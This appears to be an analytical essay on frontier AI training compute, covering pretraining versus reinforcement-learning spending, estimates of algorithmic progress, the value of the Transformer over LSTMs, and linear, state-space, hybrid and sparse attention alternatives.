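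GPT-4.5 was on or slightly above the trend that tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* found by fitting benchmark scores to compute for Meta's Llama 3 models. Those models came out over eight months, so they probably used similar methods. But *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published by Transformer, quotes Epoch AI's Josh You as believing that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. A model can therefore follow the scaling trend and still be a poor investment if a rival gets more from post-training.

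*How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* estimates that two open models, DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 and Kimi K2, each used about 3e24 FLOP for pretraining, 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5. Yet they score 142.0 and 140.6 on the ECI, against 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Even if GPT-4.5 used only 6.4e25 FLOP, the lower of Epoch AI's figures, that is still about 20 times as much as either open model. More efficient architectures and training on other models' outputs may partly explain how the open models scored higher with less pretraining compute, so post-training may not be the only cause.

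GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and scored 150.0. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, because reasoning methods had cut the pretraining needed for a given performance to very roughly a tenth. In Epoch's illustration, a model given $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one given $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old post-training.

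OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself but, according to Epoch AI, had too little time. A larger model takes more compute for every RL attempt and every experiment, and OpenAI would also have needed more good tasks for RL. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Post-training a smaller model as far as possible was the faster way to a better product. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

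Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because post-training could not keep growing faster than the total budget and OpenAI was about to receive many more chips. It therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### What is known about the largest models of 2026

The prediction appears to have been right. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a similar number. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, referred to GPUs rather than racks. PC Gamer took Huang to mean racks in *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), but 100,000 racks of 72 GPUs each would hold 7.2 million GPUs, far more than any known data centre.

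The number of GPUs allows a rough estimate of the compute. A Blackwell GPU is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 100,000 of them are equivalent to 250,000 H100s. For 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic:

250,000 × 1e15 FLOP per second × 40% × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 9e26 FLOP

In 8-bit arithmetic, the total would be about 1.7e27. Both figures are above Grok 4's 5e26 but below the 3.3e27 that growth of 5x a year would have produced by September 2026. Both assume a 100-day run, and a 50-day run would halve them.

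A larger training run doesn't necessarily mean more pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without saying how much compute each received. Brockman said that much of the compute went into safety and alignment. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 42.4 per cent on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 30.3 per cent for its predecessor, while using substantially fewer output tokens. That gain could come from better pretraining or better RL, but not from more inference.

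The case that Anthropic has made larger pretraining runs relies on estimates based on its prices. The independent analyst who made the year-by-year hardware projection guesses that Claude Mythos 5 has 10 trillion parameters, 1.3 trillion of them active, and that Claude Opus 4.8 has 3 trillion, with 650 billion active. The analyst calculates that the memory and processing for a model of Mythos's supposed size would cost $0.79 per million input tokens and $12.50 per million output tokens. Anthropic charges $10 and $50, which implies a gross margin of 88 to 89 per cent for the usual mix of tokens. That is consistent with an outside claim of more than 85 per cent, but a smaller model with a higher margin would fit the same prices.

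| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs | Disclosed |
| Astra took about 9e26 to 1.7e27 FLOP | Calculated from the GPU count and an assumed duration |
| Astra's size and its split between pretraining and RL | Not disclosed |
| Mythos 5 has about 10 trillion parameters and had more pretraining than Opus 4.8 | Inferred from prices and likely hardware |

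Speed is also a poor guide to a model's size. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models from $15 to $5 per million input tokens and from $75 to $25 per million output tokens, and the new model also generated tokens faster. One reader of the analyst's essay concluded that the model had become much smaller, but the analyst attributes the change to better serving hardware. Comparing prices over time can be misleading, since output tokens from OpenAI's Astra cost a third as much as GPT-4.5's even though Astra had the larger training run. There is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's total training runs grew in 2026, but only indirect evidence that either company's pretraining runs did.

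### Why the stages may be complements

According to TBPN Digest's *Greg Brockman traces OpenAI's journey from GPT-1 to GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI treats pretraining, RL and inference as multiplying one another's benefits. A simple version for the two training stages is:

score = constant + a × ln(pretraining compute) + b × ln(RL compute)

Suppose a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds a points to a model's score, and a tenfold increase in RL compute adds b points. For a fixed training budget, the score is highest when RL gets b/(a + b) of the budget. RL should therefore get half if the two increases help equally, and a third if the RL increase helps half as much. At the best split, an extra dollar raises the score by the same amount in either stage. Post-training can have a much higher return than pretraining only while developers are still adjusting their spending to a new method, as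 they were in 2024 and 2025.

The interaction is probably stronger than in this formula. RL achieves more with a stronger base model, as Khatri's experiments showed. Pretraining may also reduce the need for inference compute. Epoch AI notes that models are rapidly getting better at solving problems without writing out any reasoning, a trend that RL doesn't seem to drive and that may require larger models.

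To measure these effects, a developer could pretrain models of several sizes with the same data and methods, give each several amounts of RL, and test all of them at several token limits. Comparing runs with the same total training compute, such as 1e25 FLOP split 90:10, 50:50 and 10:90 between pretraining and RL, would show which split scores best. The experiment should include base models without RL that can use many tokens, for example by voting over repeated attempts, since Ord's comparison lacks that result. The tests should also cover work unlike the RL tasks, because otherwise the experiment would favour post-training.

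A fair budget has to include the cost of using the model:

total compute = pretraining + RL + 2 × active parameters × tokens per answer × number of answers

For a model with 1 trillion active parameters, lengthening each answer from 1,000 to 30,000 tokens adds about 5.8e16 FLOP. After ten billion answers, the extra inference would exceed Grok 4's entire training compute. A company serving a popular chatbot should therefore train its model more to shorten its answers, while one working on a few thousand research problems can run a weaker model for much longer on each.

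## What past changes of architecture were worth, and how soon another could take over

A developer can also get more from a fixed training budget by improving the architecture, the training recipe or the data. Published estimates of the gain from such improvements range from less than 2x to 20x a year. They differ partly because researchers measure different things, and partly because the move to the Transformer after 2017 seems to have become more valuable as training runs grew.

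### Converting a better method into compute

Researchers call the multiplier in effective compute a compute-equivalent gain. It is the compute the old method would need to reach a given result, divided by the compute the new method used.

Some gains are the same at every scale. Others grow with scale because the new method has a steeper scaling law. Suppose loss falls as compute to the power −0.05 with the current method and −0.055 with a new one, and the two do equally well at 1e22 FLOP. For a run of C FLOP, the new method's gain is:

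gain = (C / 1e22)^(0.055/0.05 − 1) = (C / 1e22)^0.1

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the steeper method | Gain from a constant 3x method |
|---|---|---|
| 1e19 | 0.5x | 3x |
| 1e22 | 1x | 3x |
| 1e24 | 1.6x | 3x |
| 1e26 | 2.5x | 3x |
| 1e29 | 5x | 3x |

At 1e19 FLOP, the steeper method is only half as efficient as the method it would replace. It performs worse than the constant method in every test below about 6e26 FLOP, which is slightly more than Grok 4 used. At 1e29 FLOP, it is as good as giving the method it would replace five times the compute, or one year of growth at the present trend.

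### How fast methods have improved

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a reduction of nearly 3x a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on a 2024 study for its range of 2x to 6x.

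Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale, and its main approach gives about 6x a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares these figures with others, including a 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
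| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3x | 2x to 40x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| Scher, 2025 | 20x | 2x to 200x |

Scher's range is an 80 per cent interval and the others are 95 per cent intervals. The 2024 study's interval was originally much narrower, equivalent to 1.8x to 5.3x, but widened when the researchers updated the data.

Scher estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score falls, by finding successive models that reached it with less compute. So few models are suitable that one pair can produce an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the compute, which extrapolates to a 5^12-fold, or 244-million-fold, reduction a year.

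Matching an existing model is also easier than surpassing it. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation lets a developer copy its best model with little extra compute, but the developer needs something else to surpass it.

Estimates from statistical models have a different weakness, because they may assume all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimates in either direction, and that true progress might be up to nine times slower than one published rate.

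The Epoch AI essay estimates growth of about 10x a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 50x. From Grok 4's release to January 2030, growth of 3x a year compounds to 140x, and 10x a year to about 32,000x. Forecasters are therefore much less certain about the effective compute of a 2030 model than about its physical compute.

### How much comes from better data

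If methods had improved 10x a year, they would have improved about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe because the two designs are so similar. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better training data.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested this by combining public model recipes from 2019 to 2025, ranging from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with public text collections from the same years. The earliest collection had about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, while the latest came from crawls of the whole web, filtered by a trained classifier. The resulting models, each trained with up to 1e19 FLOP, were compared on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

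Newer data was worth 12.0x as much compute, and newer recipes 3.7x. Together, the newest recipe and newest data were worth about 15x over the six years, or 1.57x a year. That is barely more than the gain from data alone, and less than the 44x that multiplying the two separate gains would give.

The balance could be different at the frontier. Large models can absorb more poor text than small ones, which have little capacity to waste on it. A developer short of data also can't filter aggressively without repeating what remains many times. And Patel and Han point out that improvements in model design kept training stable and affordable as runs grew, a benefit their experiment could not measure.

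### What the move to Transformers was worth

Before Transformers, language models were usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), recurrent networks that read one token at a time and update a running memory. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the gain from switching to Transformers and from many smaller improvements.

They first removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time, and most were worth less than 2x. The separate gains, including the move from LSTMs, multiply to 21.7x, but all the changes together gave only 7.9x.

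They then trained both designs at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9x at an easily reached loss to 29x at a lower one. A Transformer stripped of most later improvements scaled almost exactly like a modern one, so those improvements evidently gave a roughly constant gain. Extrapolating to 1.3e22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, gives this breakdown:

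| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan's split between parameters and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

The total works out to 2.1x a year. In 2024, Ho and colleagues found a total of 22,000x for the same period, which is 6.5 times larger. Better data and tokenizers could explain some of the gap.

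The 352x estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 1e17 FLOP, so the estimate extends their curve by a factor of more than 100,000. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers but very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have kept up for longer. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, the two largest algorithmic changes still accounted for most of the gain.

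If these findings are right, part of what forecasters measure as algorithmic progress comes from growth in compute rather than new ideas. Relative to an LSTM, a mixture-of-experts Transformer appears to improve 63 per cent a year only because training compute grows 4.1x a year. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, its advantage stays at about 2x. A forecaster who multiplies 5x growth in compute by 3x growth from algorithms assumes that algorithms would still contribute 3x if compute grew more slowly. If compute grew only 2x a year, the apparent 63 per cent improvement over an LSTM would fall to about 27 per cent.

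### Why small tests mislead

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten architectures and found that the best one could change with scale. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) notes that automated search produced image-recognition networks, such as EfficientNet, that beat human designs but did not always scale well. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale.

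One likely reason is that a built-in assumption, such as that nearby words matter most, saves a small model from learning the pattern. A large model can learn it from data, and the assumption then only hinders it. Poor tuning can also distort a comparison. Researchers long considered Adam, a popular rule for adjusting parameters, much better for Transformers than the simpler stochastic gradient descent. Gundlach and colleagues struggled to make the simpler rule work with large batches, but they cite a 2025 experiment in which it performed nearly as well as Adam with the right settings.

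Small-scale tests can also miss an architecture's benefits. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. An architecture that likewise helps only larger models would look like a failure in a university laboratory.

Leading developers can afford larger tests. At Grok 4's estimated cost per FLOP, a 1e24 FLOP run costs about $1 million and a 1e25 FLOP run about $10 million. A company could therefore test dozens of candidates at scales where a steeper scaling law begins to show. It would have little reason to publish the best one, so outsiders might not learn of a successor until well after a company had started using it.

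### Chips and software built for Transformers

A new architecture also has to run fast on existing hardware. AI chips are most efficient when multiplying large matrices, and training a Transformer involves many such multiplications because each layer can process every token of a text at once. An LSTM has to finish one token before starting the next, so an 8,000-token text takes 8,000 sequential steps, most of them too small to use a chip's full capacity.

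An architecture that needs fewer FLOP may not train faster if it has lower utilisation. For example, if a successor needs a third of the operations but achieves 10 per cent utilisation instead of 40, training takes a third longer on the same chips.

Software widens the gap between the Transformer and a new architecture, which would start without most of the optimizations engineers have spent years developing. These include FlashAttention, which speeds up attention by moving less data to and from memory, and similar work on serving models and training them in shorter number formats. Developers also commit to chips long before they know which architecture they will want. Anthropic's TPU leases, for example, last five years, so some chips chosen for today's models will still be in use in 2030.

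The Transformer's advantage is smaller over a design that also consists mostly of large matrix multiplications. Newer recurrent methods do much better than LSTMs here, and coding agents may make it quicker to write fast software for them. Even so, hardware favours changes that a developer can make a few layers at a time.

### How long a takeover could take

The Transformer paper appeared in June 2017, and GPT-3, which was well ahead of other language models in scale, followed in May 2020. A successor that took the same 35 months would have to be public by February 2027 to be used in the largest model of January 2030, or by January 2028 for a model released at the end of that year. On this precedent, a successor in use by 2030 is more likely to be a method researchers have already proposed than one nobody has thought of yet.

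Thirty-five months could be too long an estimate because the field now has far more money and people, or too short because Transformers have much more specialised hardware and software behind them than LSTMs did. A new training method can spread faster than a new architecture because it can start from an existing model. Reinforcement learning for reasoning made up about half of Grok 4's training compute ten months after the first public reasoning model.

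Gwern, an independent writer who catalogued many efficient alternatives to attention, concluded in mid-2023 that none had displaced standard Transformers in more than a few niches. Developers have since used such alternatives in large models, but these models are hybrids that keep some full attention.

The researcher Jonathan Frankle has bet that a "Transformer-like model" will hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027, as Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* words it, and fellow researcher Sasha Rush has taken the other side. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave Frankle's side a 64 per cent chance in April 2026. A similar Metaculus question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), stood at 98 per cent in October 2025, though with only 19 forecasters.

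The two forecasts probably differ more over definitions than over architectures. "Transformer-like" is ambiguous, and one Manifold user asked how the bet would treat hybrids. The judges may also be unable to check whether a model qualifies, because developers of the leading closed models disclose little about their design. If hybrids count as Transformer-like, Frankle looks very likely to win, but that result would leave mostly open which architectures will be used in 2030.

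Some AI leaders expect a larger change. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, sees 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and the years from 2026 as a new age of research. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, betting that someone will find an architecture that improves on Transformers as much as Transformers improved on LSTMs.

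The 63 per cent annual improvement in Gundlach's results implies that Transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows about 2.2x with each tenfold increase in compute. If a successor performed as well as Transformers at 1e22 FLOP and then gained on them at the same rate, it would match a 1e29 FLOP Transformer run with about 4e26 FLOP, less than Grok 4 used. However, the experiments found only one architectural change of this kind, so Altman is betting on a rare event. Neither he nor Sutskever gives a date or a design in these remarks.

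### Whether AI can shorten the search

AI systems now do some of the research themselves. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

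The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the acceleration ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when other companies' models are included. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos, and that the case for sustained acceleration depends on unreleased models.

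Employees reported much larger effects on their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If the whole company is moving only twice as fast, either these ratings are too high or something other than staff effort limits most of the work.

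Large experiments are an obvious limit on how quickly a new architecture can take over. Suppose half of the Transformer's 35 months went to waiting for big training runs and new hardware, and AI doubles the speed of everything else. The total would fall to 26 months, and the latest date a successor could appear and still underlie the largest model of January 2030 would move from February to November 2027. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, including in experiment compute, but it had changed its mind several times and was not confident.

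Faster progress may also come from improving Transformers instead of replacing them. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, observed that many past improvements in pretraining data are the kind an automated researcher could find by trial and error. An architecture that only helps at large scale is harder to find this way, because each informative trial takes a lot of compute. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR's results are therefore better evidence for faster progress in general than for an early replacement of the Transformer.

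### Why a more efficient method may not reduce spending

A method that needs a fifth of the compute saves money only if the developer is content with a model that is no better, and developers have usually wanted a better one. Transformers were more efficient than LSTMs, yet developers kept training larger ones, and Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3.

A steeper scaling law also raises the return on further spending. With an exponent of −0.055 rather than −0.05, halving the loss takes about 300,000 times more compute instead of a million. Investors who doubted that the next tenfold increase in compute was worth it would have more reason to fund it.

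As GPT-5 showed, a better method can make individual training runs smaller for a while, even as the developer's total compute spending rises. A developer already at the limit of its power or credit would instead spend about the same and get a better model.

Scarce data could weaken the incentive to spend more on training. In the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, an architecture that uses its parameters more efficiently reduces the loss from limited model size but not the loss from limited data. If a successor learned no more from each token than a Transformer does, a developer with 200 trillion tokens would soon gain little by training it on more chips.

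## Linear, recurrent and sparse replacements for full attention

Most proposed successors to the Transformer replace full attention with a mechanism that needs less compute. The savings are large on very long texts but small on the shorter ones that make up most of pretraining.

### Where attention gets expensive

To process a token, a network does 2 FLOP for each active parameter and also compares the token with earlier ones. In each layer, comparing it with one earlier token takes 2 FLOP for every number in the token's list, and mixing in the earlier token's information takes 2 more. An average token has half the text before it, so:

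FLOP per token ≈ 2 × parameters + 2 × layers × context × width

Context is the length of the text in tokens, and width is how many numbers represent each token. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. The last column below shows how much of the total work a developer would save if three-quarters of the attention layers made no comparisons.

| Context (tokens) | Attention relative to all other work | Total work saved |
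|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 4% | 3% |
| 128,000 | 65% | 30% |
| 1 million | 510% | 63% |

Meta used 8,000-token texts for most of Llama's pretraining, so that part would have needed only about 4 per cent less compute even if attention had taken none. Reducing attention's compute matters more for reading long documents, running agents and reinforcement learning (RL). With full attention, a million-token RL attempt by a model with Llama's dimensions takes six times as many FLOP as an estimate based on the parameter count alone.

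Long texts also fill up memory. To avoid recomputing its work on earlier tokens, a Transformer stores some of the results in a key-value cache, which grows with every token. Llama's cache takes about 0.5 megabytes per token in 16-bit format, or about 520 gigabytes for a million tokens, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Requests in a batch can share one copy of the parameters, but each needs its own cache.

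### A memory of fixed size

An attention layer computes three lists of numbers from each token, called a query, a key and a value. Full attention compares the current token's query q with the key k_j of each earlier token j, gives that token a weight proportional to exp(q · k_j), and outputs the weighted average of the values. Because of the exponential, the computer has to calculate each weight separately, so it must keep every key and value.

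Linear attention drops the exponential. The output is then a plain sum of (q · k_j) × v_j, and the computer can combine the keys and values before it knows the query:

S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

output_t = S_tᵀ q_t

The matrix S is the layer's memory. If each key and each value has 128 numbers, S has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, as many as a key-value cache stores for 64 tokens. S stays that size however long the text gets, and each new token takes the same amount of computation.

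This simple version never erases anything. Suppose a text gives Ann's room number as 5 and later corrects it to 7. If both statements produce the same key (of length 1), looking up Ann's room returns 5 + 7 = 12. The delta rule fixes this by first reading what the memory already holds for the key, then writing only the difference:

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t k_t (v_t − S_{t−1}ᵀ k_t)ᵀ

With β = 1, the lookup now returns 7. The update is one step of gradient descent on the error in the stored value, which links these layers to proposals for networks that keep learning while they run.

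Old information that nothing contradicts would still stay in memory indefinitely. The gated delta rule therefore shrinks the whole memory by a factor α_t, between 0 and 1, before each correction:

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

The network computes α and β from the current token, so it can learn when to forget. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, replaces the single α with a separate forgetting rate for each of the 128 rows of the memory. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced it in a model that also keeps some full attention.

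State-space models arrive at nearly the same equations from control theory, where a hidden state evolves according to h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t and the output is C h_t. In early versions, A, B and C were the same for every token. Mamba made the model selective by letting the current token determine how much to store and how much to forget. Its successor, Mamba-2, uses a single forgetting factor per head (one of several memories that work side by side in a layer):

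S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

This is linear attention with forgetting but without the delta rule's correction. xLSTM, a modern revision of the LSTM, also uses a matrix as its memory.

Unlike the original LSTM, these designs can process many tokens in parallel during training. Because each update is linear in S, the computer can split the text into chunks, process each chunk's tokens together using large matrix multiplications, and pass only the memory on to the next chunk. With 64 tokens per chunk, an 8,000-token text takes 125 sequential steps instead of 8,000.

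### Why a fixed memory loses details

A head with 128-number keys can store at most 128 unrelated key-value pairs exactly. Beyond that number, the entries interfere with one another. A large model has many heads, but their combined capacity is still fixed, while a text can contain any number of names, figures and lines of code that the model may need to repeat exactly.

*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) tested recall with made-up phone books. Models with 8 billion parameters were given a list of names and numbers, then asked for one person's number. The Transformer was almost always right up to 4,096 tokens, the length it had trained on. Mamba and Mamba-2 began making mistakes at about 500 tokens, and training Mamba-2 on three times as much data did not fix this. The Mamba models' wrong answers often had several correct digits in the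 right places, so their memory had kept an approximate version of the entry.

The models did better when the prompt gave the person's name before the phone book, because they could then select the right entry to keep. But accuracy still fell before the input reached 4,096 tokens. Recall is limited partly by memory capacity and partly by having to select what to store before the question appears.

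Better update rules can help linear attention store and recall information. *Kimi Linear* reports tests of two-layer networks on reversing a random sequence, recalling values by their keys and keeping track of 64 separate stacks of items. Kimi Delta Attention was the most accurate as sequences grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, while Mamba-2 failed all three tasks. The Kimi Linear model still includes full-attention layers because retrieval from long texts remained the main weakness of purely linear designs.

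Hybrid models combine the two approaches. Most layers carry a fixed-size state, and a few keep full attention to look up individual tokens (Raschka, *Hybrid attention*). These few attention layers can be enough for exact recall. Waleffe's group put four of them in a 56-layer Mamba-2 model and trained it further on long texts. The model then answered phone-book questions perfectly, even when the book exceeded 150,000 tokens.

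### Reading only part of the text

Another way to save compute is to keep the stored tokens but compare each new token with fewer of them. Sliding-window attention compares each token only with a fixed number of the most recent ones, so its total compute grows in proportion to the text's length. Information from further back can still reach a token indirectly, moving up to one window per layer. With a window of 1,024 tokens and 60 layers, it could in principle travel about 60,000 tokens, but exact details may be lost over so many steps.

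Sparse attention selects a limited set of earlier tokens from anywhere in the text. If a token at the end of a million-token text attends to 2,000 others, its main attention calculation is 500 times smaller. Finding those 2,000 requires a light search that usually still covers all the earlier tokens, so the total computation keeps a quadratic part, though a much smaller one. Sparse attention also usually keeps the whole cache in memory, so it saves less memory than linear attention but can recover any detail that the search finds.

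### Comparisons at equal size and data

Waleffe and colleagues ran the first large controlled comparison in 2024. They trained a Transformer, a pure Mamba-2 model and a hybrid, all with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. Of the hybrid's 56 layers, 28 were feed-forward, 24 were Mamba-2 and four were attention. In smaller trial models, loss had been lowest when about 8 per cent of the layers were attention.

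Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison for a mixture-of-experts model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Their model alternates three Kimi Delta Attention layers with one full-attention layer. The baseline used full attention in every layer, with a compressed key-value cache. Both models were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe.

| Alternative | Test | Full attention | Alternative |
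|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Mamba-2, 8B | Average of 12 standard tasks | 53.2 | 54.7 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid, 8B | Average of 12 standard tasks | 53.2 | 55.8 |
| Kimi Linear, 48B | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| Kimi Linear, 48B | Average of long-context tests | 52.2 | 54.5 |

Pure Mamba-2 beat the Transformer on average across standard tasks but failed the phone-book test, so averages can hide the recall problem. Scores also depend on how much training the models have had. After 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 29 per cent on exam questions with lettered answers, and the Transformer scored 46 per cent. The two were nearly level only when the prompt left out the answer options and the test compared the probabilities of the full answers. Mamba-2's low score apparently came from difficulty with the multiple-choice format rather than a lack of knowledge, and by 3.5 trillion tokens the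 gap on the lettered version had shrunk to 1.4 points.

Kimi Linear has a broad lead over full attention, but not the sizeable lead on every task that the paper's abstract claims. In the paper's tables, full attention scores higher on several tasks, including the long-context tests Frames (60.5 against 58.8) and LongBench v2 (36.1 against 35.0). The hybrid improved faster during RL on maths problems. It also cut the cache by up to 75 per cent, processed a million-token prompt 2.9 times faster and generated tokens up to six times faster at that length.

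An experiment with smaller models, all trained with the same FLOP budget, shows how much compute a hybrid might save in pretraining. Perplexity on held-out text was 5.77 with full attention throughout, 5.65 with three linear layers for each full one, and 5.82 with 15 for each full one. With the scaling exponent of 0.05 from Kaplan and colleagues, the improvement from 5.77 to 5.65 is equivalent to training with about 1.3 times as much compute. If training compute grows 5x a year, it increases by that much in only about two months. The conversion is rough because the exponent comes from different models and data.

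*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive scaling comparison, and tests xLSTM, which uses no full attention, against Llama-style Transformers. It covers 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 2 trillion tokens. xLSTM had lower loss for the same compute, over a compute range of almost five orders of magnitude. For a given amount of compute, the best xLSTM model was also larger than the best Transformer, while models of the same size reached about the same loss in either design. The gain therefore seems to come from using less compute to compare tokens, which leaves more for a larger model.

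That source of gain should shrink as models grow. A dense Transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, so the ratio of attention compute to all other compute is roughly context / (12 × width). At the study's usual context of 8,192 tokens, this ratio is 67 per cent for a width of 1,024, 17 per cent for a width of 4,096 and only 4 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B. A comparison of small models can therefore greatly overstate the pretraining compute a frontier developer would save, unless the developer also trains on much longer texts.

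Beck and colleagues also found that, on a single GPU, xLSTM took 30 to 50 per cent less time than a Transformer of the same size to start answering a 16,000-token prompt. But they judged the models' quality only by loss, which is a poor measure of exact recall because relatively few tokens depend on recall. They did not test long-context tasks or mixture-of-experts models, and some of them work for NXAI, the company behind xLSTM. To support a claim that a model without full attention can replace a Transformer, an independent group would need to test recall and reasoning at the full advertised context length, as well as speed.

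### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

The Chinese developer MiniMax abandoned hybrids after gaining more practical experience with them than most companies. Its early-2025 model used lightning attention, a form of linear attention, with one full-attention layer in every eight. While developing it, the company also tried hybrids with sliding windows of 256 to 1,024 tokens (*MiniMax-01*, 2025). But its M2 model, released in October 2025, used full attention in every layer.

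The hybrid was meant to save compute, and it had looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks of the time. Sun explains in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that its weakness on problems requiring several linked steps of reasoning became clear only at larger scale. The team designed tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but didn't know whether those tests would predict performance in still larger models. Finding out would have taken a lot of compute.

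Sun, who led M2's pretraining, also describes problems with running linear attention:

- Chips often wait for memory, even in training.
- The state is sensitive to rounding, which makes it hard to store in short number formats.
- Services save work by reusing the cache for text that several requests share. With a fixed state, they can resume only from points where they saved a copy.
- Many systems draft several tokens cheaply and then check them together. After a wrong guess, a recurrent model has to restore its earlier state.

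In theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention from a few thousand tokens, but these problems raise that threshold in practice. Sun thought they could be solved and expected linear and sparse attention to become more useful as texts grew longer.

MiniMax also tried to convert an existing model to a mix of full and sliding-window attention by training it further. Performance fell noticeably as texts got longer. Some attention heads had learned early in pretraining to find and copy distant information, and further training could hardly change them. The team couldn't exempt all of those heads from the conversion because finding them all was nearly impossible. A developer may therefore have to choose its attention design before pretraining. According to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, the final M2 had 62 full-attention layers and trained on 29.2 trillion tokens,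 about 20 times as many as the models in the Kimi Linear comparison used.

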